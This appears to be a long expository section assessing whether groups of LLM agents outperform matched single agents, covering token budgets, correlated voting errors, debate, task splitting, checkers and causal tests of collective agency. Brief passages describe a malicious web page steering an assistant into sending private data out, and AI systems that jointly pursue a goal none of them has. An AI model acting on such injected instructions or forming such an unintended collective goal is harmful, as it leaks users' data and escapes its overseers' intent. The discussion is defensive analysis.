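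But this group had a serious design fault. The coordinator gave orders without seeing the tool descriptions, and when it ordered a change to a record, the second agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A repair raised this share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment with the repaired group. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this group but weaker evidence against groups in general.

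Yang and Shi also had one agent go through the group's cycle of planning and review by itself, under the group's token limit. On the phone company's tasks, with a small Gemini model, this agent solved 36%, the ordinary single agent 34% and the group 12%. Since the cycle did not lower the single agent's score, the group's loss came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions from the coordinator. The test cannot separate these two causes.

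Even the one tie depended on the test conditions. When Yang and Shi used a different model to play the customer, the group gained 10 points. An assessor who finds a gain of this size should vary the conditions before relying on it.

Plotting the gain against the single agent's score is a misleading way to look for a threshold. The gain is the group's score minus the single agent's, so a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the gain. The points will then slope downwards even if ability has no effect on the gain. If luck accounts for 20% of the variation in single-agent scores, the slope will be −0.2 when the true slope is zero. Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability in the other two businesses. With that measure, their data were too noisy to show whether the gain falls as single agents get stronger.

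### The limit on a network of delegates

Theory also gives a reason to expect groups to lose some of these comparisons. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that a network of agents cannot beat one ideal decision-maker who sees all the information the network receives from outside.

Call the correct answer Y, and call everything that enters the network from outside E. This includes the documents that all the agents share and anything that individual agents learn from a search or a test. The agents pass messages along, perhaps with some randomness, until the last one takes an action A. A loss function ℓ(A, Y) measures how bad this action is, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. V(E) is the lowest average loss that any rule for choosing an action from E can achieve. The theorem is that

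average of ℓ(A, Y) ≥ V(E)

and the argument has four steps.

1. The messages flow through the network without loops, so the final action depends only on E and on the agents' random choices.
2. These random choices contain no information about Y beyond what is already in E. Tossing a coin tells an agent nothing about which schools will flood.
3. A single decision-maker who has E could therefore imitate the whole network. It could make random choices with the same probabilities, work out every message and take the resulting action. Its average loss would equal the network's.
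4. Imitating the network is only one of the rules available to this decision-maker. Its best rule must do at least as well.

Suppose the documents make it 70% likely that a school lies in a flood zone. A network that answers "yes" with probability q will be right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is never more than 0.7, however long the agents discuss the school, and someone who always answers "yes" reaches 0.7 without any discussion. The condition that there are no loops still allows back-and-forth conversation, because one can draw each turn as a separate step.

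Passing messages can also lose information. Suppose all the agents work from the same documents B, but the last one sees only a message M. If the last agent reports a probability for each answer and the loss is logarithmic, a standard measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, then the extra loss caused by communication is exactly

I(Y; B | M)

The loss is the information about the correct answer that the documents contain but the message leaves out. In a chain of agents, the losses at each step add up.

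New information from outside can improve the decision. An agent can add to E by running a program to see whether it works, but not by only rereading the draft. For the baseline to be fair, though, the single agent must also be able to run the program. As Ao and colleagues point out, if one system has more tools, documents or room for its final messages, we cannot conclude from a difference in scores that the division of labour was responsible.

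Experiments by Ao and colleagues illustrate both effects. The model GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly on its own. The researchers then arranged three copies in a relay. The first analysed the question but was told not to answer it, the second saw only this analysis, and the third chose an answer based on what the second had written. Accuracy fell to 43.5%. With five copies it was 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

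Few developers would build a group in which most members never see the question, so these figures are poor evidence about groups in general. They do show how much information a message can lose. The message's format matters a lot. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay reached 75.2% when it passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when it used prose. In a separate test of the effect of new information, a single agent's accuracy on questions about invented entities rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when it could look them up.

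### Why real models may still gain from dividing the work

The ideal decision-maker takes in all the information at once, overlooks nothing and always draws the best conclusion. Real models have limited context windows and do not use all the text inside them equally well. Five real agents can therefore beat one real agent with the same information, though not the ideal decision-maker.

Tran and Kiela express this in terms of information. Let C be the full context and C′ the part that a single agent effectively uses. A group's messages M cannot contain more information about the answer than C, because the agents produce them from C, but they can contain more than C′. If a single agent loses track of a long file, three agents that each read a third of it may pass on facts that the single agent would have missed.

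To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to an open model, Qwen3-30B. They compared a single agent with a sequential group, in which a planner splits a question into steps, workers solve the steps one after another, and a final agent combines the results. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the group did better. Deleting tokens gave the group no such lead, and it stayed behind the single agent when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

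A single agent can also read a long file in parts, saving notes between them, and a fair baseline should allow this. But one agent cannot match the speed of several agents reading at the same time. If the outcome includes a deadline, a group may achieve something that its best member could not, even with the same total budget. The theorem does not exclude this, because it does not include time.

The theorem also treats the outside information as fixed, whereas real agents often decide what to look up. A group that searches in several directions may find better evidence than a single agent with the same tools. To measure this gain, the assessor should give the single agent the same access to sources without handing it the documents the group found. If the single agent does worse than the group in this test but equally well once it receives those documents, the group's advantage came from its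 search.

### Comparisons at equal token budgets

Tran and Kiela's main experiment used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require a model to connect several facts. They tested four models and five kinds of group, and limited the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The agents in a group had the same limit between them as the single agent had alone. The table gives the average accuracy for the single agent and three of the groups. In the debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the group with separate roles, two agents try to answer, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.

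| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The groups outperform the single agent only when limited to 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for either side to reason usefully. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average, but with large budgets the debate and the group with separate roles are within one point of it. Equal budgets therefore remove the groups' advantage on these questions, but this doesn't show that every group is worse.

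Some individual results favour the groups. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, the debate group answered 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and the plain single agent 41.9%. But the single agent reached 45.5% when the prompt encouraged it to think for longer, which reduces the apparent gain from 5.1 to 1.5 points. Token limits for the Gemini models are also only approximate, and the sequential group produced more visible reasoning than the single agent under the same nominal limit.

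An average score can hide tasks that only the group can do. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the sequential group answered 72 MuSiQue questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent answered 124 that the group got wrong. The single agent may still be able to answer some of the 72, because its results also depend on how the questions are worded. A thorough rewording raised its score from 33.1% to 35.8%. An assessor should repeat such tasks several times, preferably with more than one model. Yang and Shi ran each of their 150 customer-service tasks three times, using four OpenAI and Google models. There was no task on which the group did better than the single agent with at least three of the models, and there were 18 on which it did worse with all four.

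*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared groups designed automatically by software with a single model that answered several times and returned its most common answer. The groups consistently did worse and cost up to ten times as much, although Yang and Shi mention an exception on a set of difficult mathematics questions. On one dataset, groups designed by human experts did better than the automatic ones and used their budget more efficiently. Part of the problem therefore lay in the automatic designs, which Jwalapuram and colleagues found needlessly complex.

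Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse at programming than one alone, although human developers routinely divide such work. Most of the models in these comparisons are small or no longer recent, and many of the tasks fit into one context window, so the results are weaker evidence of what the strongest current models could do together on a project that takes weeks.

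The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports a more favourable result from an artificial market for agents. The agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually specialise. In tests that included mathematics, finance and chip design, the groups improved with experience. The institute cautiously concludes that a population of limited agents can become substantially more capable than any single member. This counts as a group gain only if the single member had the whole group's budget and as much practice on the same kind of task. If it had only its own share, the comparison is like the one between 62% and 74% in the invented example.

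## Finding where the extra capacity comes from

A developer whose group has beaten its matched baseline still has to find out why, or the next group may lack whatever made the first one work. Explanations often confuse the claim that a single language model can do better than any of the people whose writing it learned from with the claim that several models can do better than one. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, because the single agent in the baseline learned from the same people and has the same advantage.

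### How one model can exceed the people it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a definition. A model transcends its sources if its average score R is higher than that of the best expert it learned to imitate:

R(model) > maxᵢ R(expert i)

A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts cannot score higher on average than the best of them. If every training example comes from a randomly chosen expert, the model gives each answer as often as the experts did, so its average score equals the average of theirs.

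The model can do better by not copying these proportions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each continuation in proportion to its probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in a position, while the rest spread evenly over six weaker moves. A model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, which would win a vote among the players.

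Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained small models only on games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text and never saw a board or the rules. When the highest rating in the data was 1000 or 1300, the models played at a rating of around 1500 with the temperature near 0. When it was 1500, the model did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers think this was because the stronger players' games had too little variety, since their moves in common positions differed less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player also includes weaknesses that players at the lower level share, and a vote cannot remove those.

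Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the model mainly avoids occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing such mistakes is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, which no model could already know about, and had simulated experts write about it. Averaging worked here too. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

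But people outside a field often share the same misconception, and averaging preserves it. A model can still do well by relying on the right expert for each question. For two experts a and b, this requires

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

where r is how well an expert answers a question and g is how likely a text on that question is to come from that expert. In other words, people have to write more often about what they know. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about their own areas, the model's accuracy was almost perfect.

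The remaining possibility is to combine knowledge that no one person held. Suppose one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model that learned from both might. On such questions the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing a common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training texts raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it passed 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that the task then becomes looking up two known facts in turn.

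Combining knowledge is therefore the least well supported of these explanations. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* offers some further support. In this 2026 paper, very small networks sometimes learned a rule that they could not have found by interpolating between the training examples, although the paper warns against extending the result to large models. None of these experiments sets an upper limit for current chatbots, because developers train those further with other methods after the imitation stage.

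### Whether the output belongs to its sources

If a model's answer draws on what many people wrote, it may be partly their work. Abreu and colleagues describe a language model as an imitation of a group of people rather than of one person. The chess models got all their skill from the players' games, and answering the question about the founder's birthplace required both experts. A user who chooses the documents and corrects the drafts also contributes. On this view, a report written with a model is the joint work of the user, the model and very many authors, most of whom will never know about the report.

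The opposite answer is that people can contribute to a result without acting together. The chess players were trying to win their own games, and none of them changed a move to help the model. They resemble the traders in a wheat market, who produce a price that none of them was aiming for. Some authors did work together, such as the editors of an encyclopaedia, but they were making the encyclopaedia, not the model.

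The second answer is the right one for joint agency as defined here. The user and the model can have joint agency with respect to the report if each adjusts to what the other does, but the people who wrote the training data are not members of the group. They may still deserve credit or payment, which is a question for law and ethics. How much an output depends on any one writer varies. Leaving out one expert changes little if the model averages out the mistakes of a hundred, but an answer may depend entirely on one person if nobody else wrote about the subject.

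### Voting and correlated errors

Several models can outdo one by voting, as long as each is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The group reaches about 84%, and with enough members it would come as close to 100% as anyone liked.

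Now suppose that on 80% of the questions all five agents always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they answer independently on the rest. The result is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.837 ≈ 0.727

or about 73%, so four extra agents have added only 3 points. Even a million agents could not exceed 76%, because voting makes no difference on the questions where they all agree.

Statisticians express this loss as a number of effective votes. If N agents vote and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they reduce random variation as much as

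N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. In the example ρ is 0.8, so the five agents are worth 5 / 4.2 ≈ 1.2 votes. However large the group becomes, it is never worth more than 1/ρ votes, here 1.25. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this calculation to work by Kish from 1965. It credits Clemen and Winkler (1986) with the more general point that positively correlated forecasts carry less information than their number suggests.

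Measured correlations among copies of one model are close to the figure in the example. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies on mathematics and knowledge questions. The correlation averaged 0.78, and five copies were worth between 1.06 and 1.40 independent votes, depending on the model. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

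Copies of a model have the same most likely answer to each question, so adding copies makes the vote settle on that answer more reliably, whether it is right or wrong. Making the copies more random does not solve the problem. Raising one model's temperature meant that the group more often contained a right answer, but the vote was no more accurate because the additional answers were spread over different mistakes.

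These models had at most 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and most answered before giving any reasons. The two that reasoned first made errors that were less correlated, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the number of copies from one to 30. These gains still don't count as group gains, because repeated answers from one model belong to the matched baseline.

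*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a natural remedy, giving each copy a different method, failed in competition mathematics. One copy was told to try small cases first, another to work backwards, and so on. The paper also shows that even a correlation of 0.3 reduces the value of eight attempts to only 2.6 independent votes.

Using models from different companies helps more, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more alike in their errors. But more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies, so a developer who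 picks the best model from each company may end up with a group that shares many of the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority verdict of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

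Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Voting can therefore do harm if weaker members outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

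Mixing models does work better for numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked five models from different developers for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and averaged their answers. The average was typically off by a factor of about 28, and the best model alone by a factor of about 63. Thirty copies of either of the two best models were still off by a factor of about 50. Mixing therefore had an advantage over copies for the same number of answers, although the reference answers to about a quarter of the questions looked implausible.

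Correlated errors also affect how many votes a group should require. If a committee approves payments and a false approval costs far more than a false refusal, a bare majority may not be enough. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to show that the threshold with the lowest expected loss can change when shared errors are taken into account. If errors are positively correlated, some risk of error remains however large the committee becomes.

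### Debate

In a vote, the agents never see each other's work, so even a successful vote is not joint agency. In a debate, each agent reads the others' answers and may revise its own. Whether debate improves on voting depends on why the agents revise their answers.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses agents that simply count what the others say and move towards the more common answers. If p(t) is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then under the paper's assumptions

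average of p(t + 1), given everything said so far = p(t)

A process with this property is called a martingale. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, 60% of the answers it hears will be right, so listening to them leaves its expected accuracy at 60%. The agents may well end up agreeing, but they are no more likely to agree on the right answer than before. According to the paper, the gains people attribute to debate come mostly from the vote at the end.

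A rival theory, by Hu and colleagues, predicts that debate can beat voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two theories. In Hu and colleagues' theory, an answer that strongly fits the correct interpretation of the question makes the next round more accurate than it would otherwise be. The theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the agents. Debate can help if agents can recognise a better argument, but a good answer has no more influence than a bad one if they only count how many agents gave each answer.

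This suggests two ways to improve a debate, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) examines. More varied opening answers make it more likely that one of them is right, but do not themselves move the discussion towards it. Having agents report how confident they are does move the discussion towards the right answer, provided that they are more confident when they are right. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that debate gains more when the opening proposals leave more room for improvement, which suggests that the supply of good proposals limits what discussion can do.

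In the experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of groups of five on school mathematics problems from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 with 29, so peers beyond the first added little. Much of the gain may not have come from discussion. The prompt asked for an answer before any reasons, so revision was the agents' first chance to reason. A single agent with five times as many tokens gained 12.4 points. To find out how much discussion contributes, an assessor should have one agent revise its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing other agents' answers.

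Groups of 30 also scored 1 point lower than groups of 5 on these problems after revision. Fortuna and Bertalanič suspect that when several peers have the same wrong intermediate result, the others tend to adopt it.

### Splitting work across context windows

A group can also gain when there is more material than one model can use well, because each member reads only part of it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a well-known example. When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, each with its own context window and part of the question. The subagents search at the same time and return only what seems important, so the lead agent does not have to read everything they read. The lead agent then combines their findings or starts more subagents. It also saves its plan outside its context window, because the system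 cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

In Anthropic's internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. This is a relative improvement, so a score that rose from 40% to 76% would count as about 90% better. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided the work among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

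Anthropic's main explanation is that a group uses enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95%. But the group's 90.2% gain was measured on a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show that tokens account for four fifths of that gain.

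The comparison was probably far from equal. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. The missing test would give a single Opus 4 agent as many tokens as the group and let it save notes, clear its context window and continue with the next company. If it found the same board members, the extra tokens would explain the gain. If it found them but took ten times as long, the group's remaining advantage would be speed, which matters if the task has a deadline. Anthropic reports that running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

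Splitting a task works best when its parts are largely independent. Anthropic considers groups a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, and in 2025 it put most programming in this category. Splitting also works poorly when instructions are vague. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others repeated each other's searches on supply chains in 2025. An assessor can check the logs for this kind of duplication.

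### Different tools and private information

Members may also have tools or information that the others lack. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that can only search the web will never find something that exists only in a company's internal chat. Another agent with access to the chat could supply it.

But such a group gains nothing over the matched baseline if one agent could have had the same access. Dividing access can even do harm, as it may have done in Yang and Shi's customer-service group.

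The case is different if nobody can or should give one agent all the access and permissions a task requires. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that a company's assistant should not combine access to private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted communication with the outside, because a malicious web page could then make it send private data out of the company. They recommend dividing these powers among agents with narrow permissions, and accept that this may somewhat reduce general capability for the same amount of computing.

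If two hospitals are not allowed to exchange patient records, an agent at each hospital could share only the totals, and together the agents could detect a side effect that neither would notice alone. A single agent with all the records might do even better, but that would be illegal. In such a case, the assessor should report how the group compares with both the best agent the rules permit and a hypothetical agent with full access. If the group beats only the permitted agent, it makes good use of divided information but does not reason better than a single agent with full access would.

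Private information can also come from experience. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite its description. Other agents that then used the tool finished their tasks in 40% less time, because the tester had given them information they would otherwise have had to discover themselves. A fair single-agent baseline should therefore include the new description or allow the agent enough time to write one.

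### Checking that is easier than producing

It takes much longer to find the factors of a large number than to multiply them and see whether they are right. For tasks like this, a group needs only one member to find the answer and another to recognise it. If N independent agents are each right with probability p, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five agents each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a perfect checker choosing among their answers would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority vote. If the agents always agree on 80% of the questions and answer the rest independently, the checker's accuracy falls to 76%, because it cannot choose a right answer that no agent gave.

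A single agent solved 34.3% of the school mathematics problems on average, and a vote among 30 copies barely improved on that. At least one copy was right on 54.4% of the problems, so a perfect checker choosing among their answers could have reached that score. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that such a checker would beat a vote by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task.

On multiple-choice tests, this difference exaggerates what the group knows. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer. But if 15 people guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 98.7% of the time. The group would score 98.4% only if a checker picked the right answer every time a model gave it, and a real checker would also have to distinguish answers based on knowledge from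 lucky guesses.

The checker must also make different mistakes from the agents it checks. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated stronger models. Running a program or checking a calculation avoids much of this problem because the result does not depend on a model's judgement.

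If no such test exists, the checker can examine the reasoning instead of counting answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports better results from this than from voting. Rough estimates are harder to check this way because they have few steps that anyone can verify. Groups of 30 had a 57.3% chance of producing at least one estimate within a factor of ten of the reference, compared with 31.6% for a single agent, but further rounds of revision did not help the groups get closer.

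A single agent can also run tests and reread its own work, so the baseline must include both. A separate checker is worth adding only if it finds errors that the producer would have missed with the same tests and budget. The simplest way to find out is to plant known errors in a draft and count how many the checker and the producer each catch.

The table lists the mechanisms, starting with those that operate inside a single model.

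| Mechanism | Condition | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out mistakes in the training data | The sources make different mistakes | The model repeats a widespread misconception |
| Relying on the right source for each question | People write mostly about what they know | The model does badly where most of the texts come from non-experts |
| Combining knowledge that no one person held | The training data contain many examples of similar combinations | The model knows each fact but fails when a question needs both |
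| Voting | Members are usually right and their errors are weakly correlated | The best member does as well as the vote; unanimous answers are often wrong |
| Debate | Some opening answer is right and members can recognise it | An agent that revises alone gains as much; members agree on a wrong answer |
| Splitting work across context windows | The material is too much for one window and divides into separate parts | A single agent with the same budget and saved notes does as well; members repeat each other's searches |
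| Different tools or private information | No single agent can or may have all the access | The gain disappears when one permitted agent gets the same access |
| Checking | Recognising a right answer is easier than finding one, and the checker makes different mistakes | The checker approves planted errors; the producer finds as many by itself |

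## Testing whether the group behaves as one agent

A group can beat its matched baseline and still have no goal of its own. Testing for such a goal is useful because, if the group has one, outsiders can use it to predict much of the group's behaviour without following every message between the members. Testing also matters for safety, because several AI systems with harmless goals might together pursue a goal that none of them has, perhaps without anyone having planned the group.

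In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond count a group as a collective agent if we can predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of one goal. The members need not share an intention or think about each other's minds.

The predictions must also hold after somebody changes the circumstances. If a delivery firm's vans take the northern road every day, anyone can predict tomorrow's route without supposing that the firm wants anything. If the council closes that road, knowing that the firm is trying to deliver as cheaply as possible helps to predict which route the vans will take instead.

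### Causal games and causal abstraction

A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which several agents make decisions. It has nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs, and arrows showing which nodes influence which. Jørgensen and colleagues use a version that gives each of these nodes a second node, representing the rule that determines it. For a decision, the rule is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each situation it may face. We can then change one rule, such as the one that sets the payoff from a result, and work out how the agents revise their policies. We usually assume that each agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, given everything else in the game. When all the agents do this at once, the game is in equilibrium, and no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy.

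Causal abstraction is a way of checking a simple causal model against a detailed one, much as a physicist might check a description of a gas by its temperature against a description of its molecules. Here the detailed model contains every member, and the simple model replaces them with a single decision-maker. Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, converts a detailed outcome into a simple one, for example by adding up what the members bought. The second, ω, converts an intervention on the members into an intervention on the imaginary single agent. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

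P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω can translate, including no intervention at all. V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V\* for those of the simple one. In other words, we can intervene on the members, let them react and summarise the result, or we can summarise the intervention first and let the single agent react. Both routes must give the same probabilities. If the game has several equilibria, the two models must agree on the whole set of them.

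A group can share a goal and still fail this test. Suppose two programs each choose between an old and a new file format. Each earns 1 point if they both choose the old format, 2 points if they both choose the new one, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick the new format, but two separate agents can get stuck with the old one, because either would lose its point by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has an equilibrium that the simple model lacks, so the pair fails the test. The pair would pass if each program assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick the new format.

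### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic learning is a common method of training AI systems by trial and error. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor seeks the highest predicted reward and the critic seeks accurate predictions. Neither is trying to maximise the reward itself, yet the pair seems to do so. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model with one agent might describe the pair, but gave no argument for it.

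The argument is short when there are two actions and two possible states of the world. Action a leads to state 1 with probability s(a) and otherwise to state 0. A reward follows with probability r₀ in state 0 and r₁ in state 1.

1. The critic loses the square of the difference between its prediction and the reward. Its best prediction for each action is therefore the average reward, q(a) = (1 − s(a)) × r₀ + s(a) × r₁.
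2. The actor takes the action with the larger q(a).
3. A single agent that wanted the reward would compare the same two averages and take the same action.

Suppose the first action leads to state 1 in 20% of cases and the second in 70%, and a reward follows 10% of the time in state 0 and 90% of the time in state 1. The average rewards for the two actions are 0.26 and 0.66, so the pair takes the second action. If we swap the reward probabilities of the two states, the averages become 0.74 and 0.34, and the pair switches to the first action, as the one-agent model predicts. The two models also agree for any other probabilities, so the abstraction is valid.

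Inspecting an AI system part by part can miss an incentive that the whole system has. The standard analysis of incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. Together they do, because the reward depends on that state.

The proof assumes that the critic always finds the best prediction. The one-agent model also has no node for the critic, so it cannot be used to work out what happens if somebody tampers with the critic's predictions. The actor would then follow the false predictions, even if they led it away from the reward.

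### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

Jørgensen and colleagues accept that we can invent a goal for anything, and a sceptic could object that this makes the test empty. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes acts rationally whatever it does, so even a stone counts as an agent with a goal of this kind. But such a goal is consistent with any behaviour, so attributing it to something doesn't help us predict what that thing will do.

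They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. A stone does not qualify, because it falls by the same law whatever anyone would gain from its landing elsewhere. The actor-critic pair qualifies because it changed its choice when the rewards changed.

This only partly answers the objection, because an observer can still make up a more elaborate goal after watching the group, and several goals often fit the same behaviour. An assessor should therefore write down the suspected goal and then test it on interventions that were not used to choose it.

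Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that rules out a non-trivial collective agent in some cases. It has three assumptions:

- The simple model is a valid abstraction, and for every intervention in it there is something we could do to the members that has this effect.
- Each member whose decisions make up the group's decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other rules in the system.
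- The simple model preserves every distinction in the information on which the group's decision directly depends.

Under these assumptions the group's policy is fixed too, so the group is at most a trivial agent. The last assumption is needed because, without it, the group can seem to change its policy when none of its members has. Suppose heating programs react to frost but not to rain, and a simple model records both as bad weather. If frost becomes more common, the group will react more often to what the model records as bad weather, even though every program still follows the same policy.

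A member with a fixed policy can still respond to what it observes, as a thermostat does. This makes the proposition awkward to apply to LLM agents, because a model's parameters normally stay the same during a job while its notes and messages change what it does next. The agent's policy is fixed only if we count the notes as something it observes rather than as part of the policy.

### Countries as single agents

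Jørgensen and colleagues tried out an approximate version of the test in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much pollution to allow. A citizen's satisfaction was

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lowered a, as a tax or a campaign might. The one-agent model gave each country a goal of the same form, with its own values A, B and D. If each country pursues that goal, its pollution in equilibrium is

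q = A / (2B) − (D / B) × Q

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affect A/B. They then tested it on 500 new interventions against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels the countries would choose without any intervention.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
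|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty their best choice. The country then chooses the level with the highest total satisfaction. The sum of the citizens' satisfaction formulas has the same form as each individual formula, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The 95.0% result therefore confirms that the estimation works but is little evidence about voting. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country will behave as one agent, so its 88.6% is the more interesting result.

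The random dictator rule picks one citizen in each country and follows that citizen's preferences. On any single draw, the country pursues the dictator's goal. But the next draw may pick someone with different preferences, so no single goal predicts what the country will do across draws.

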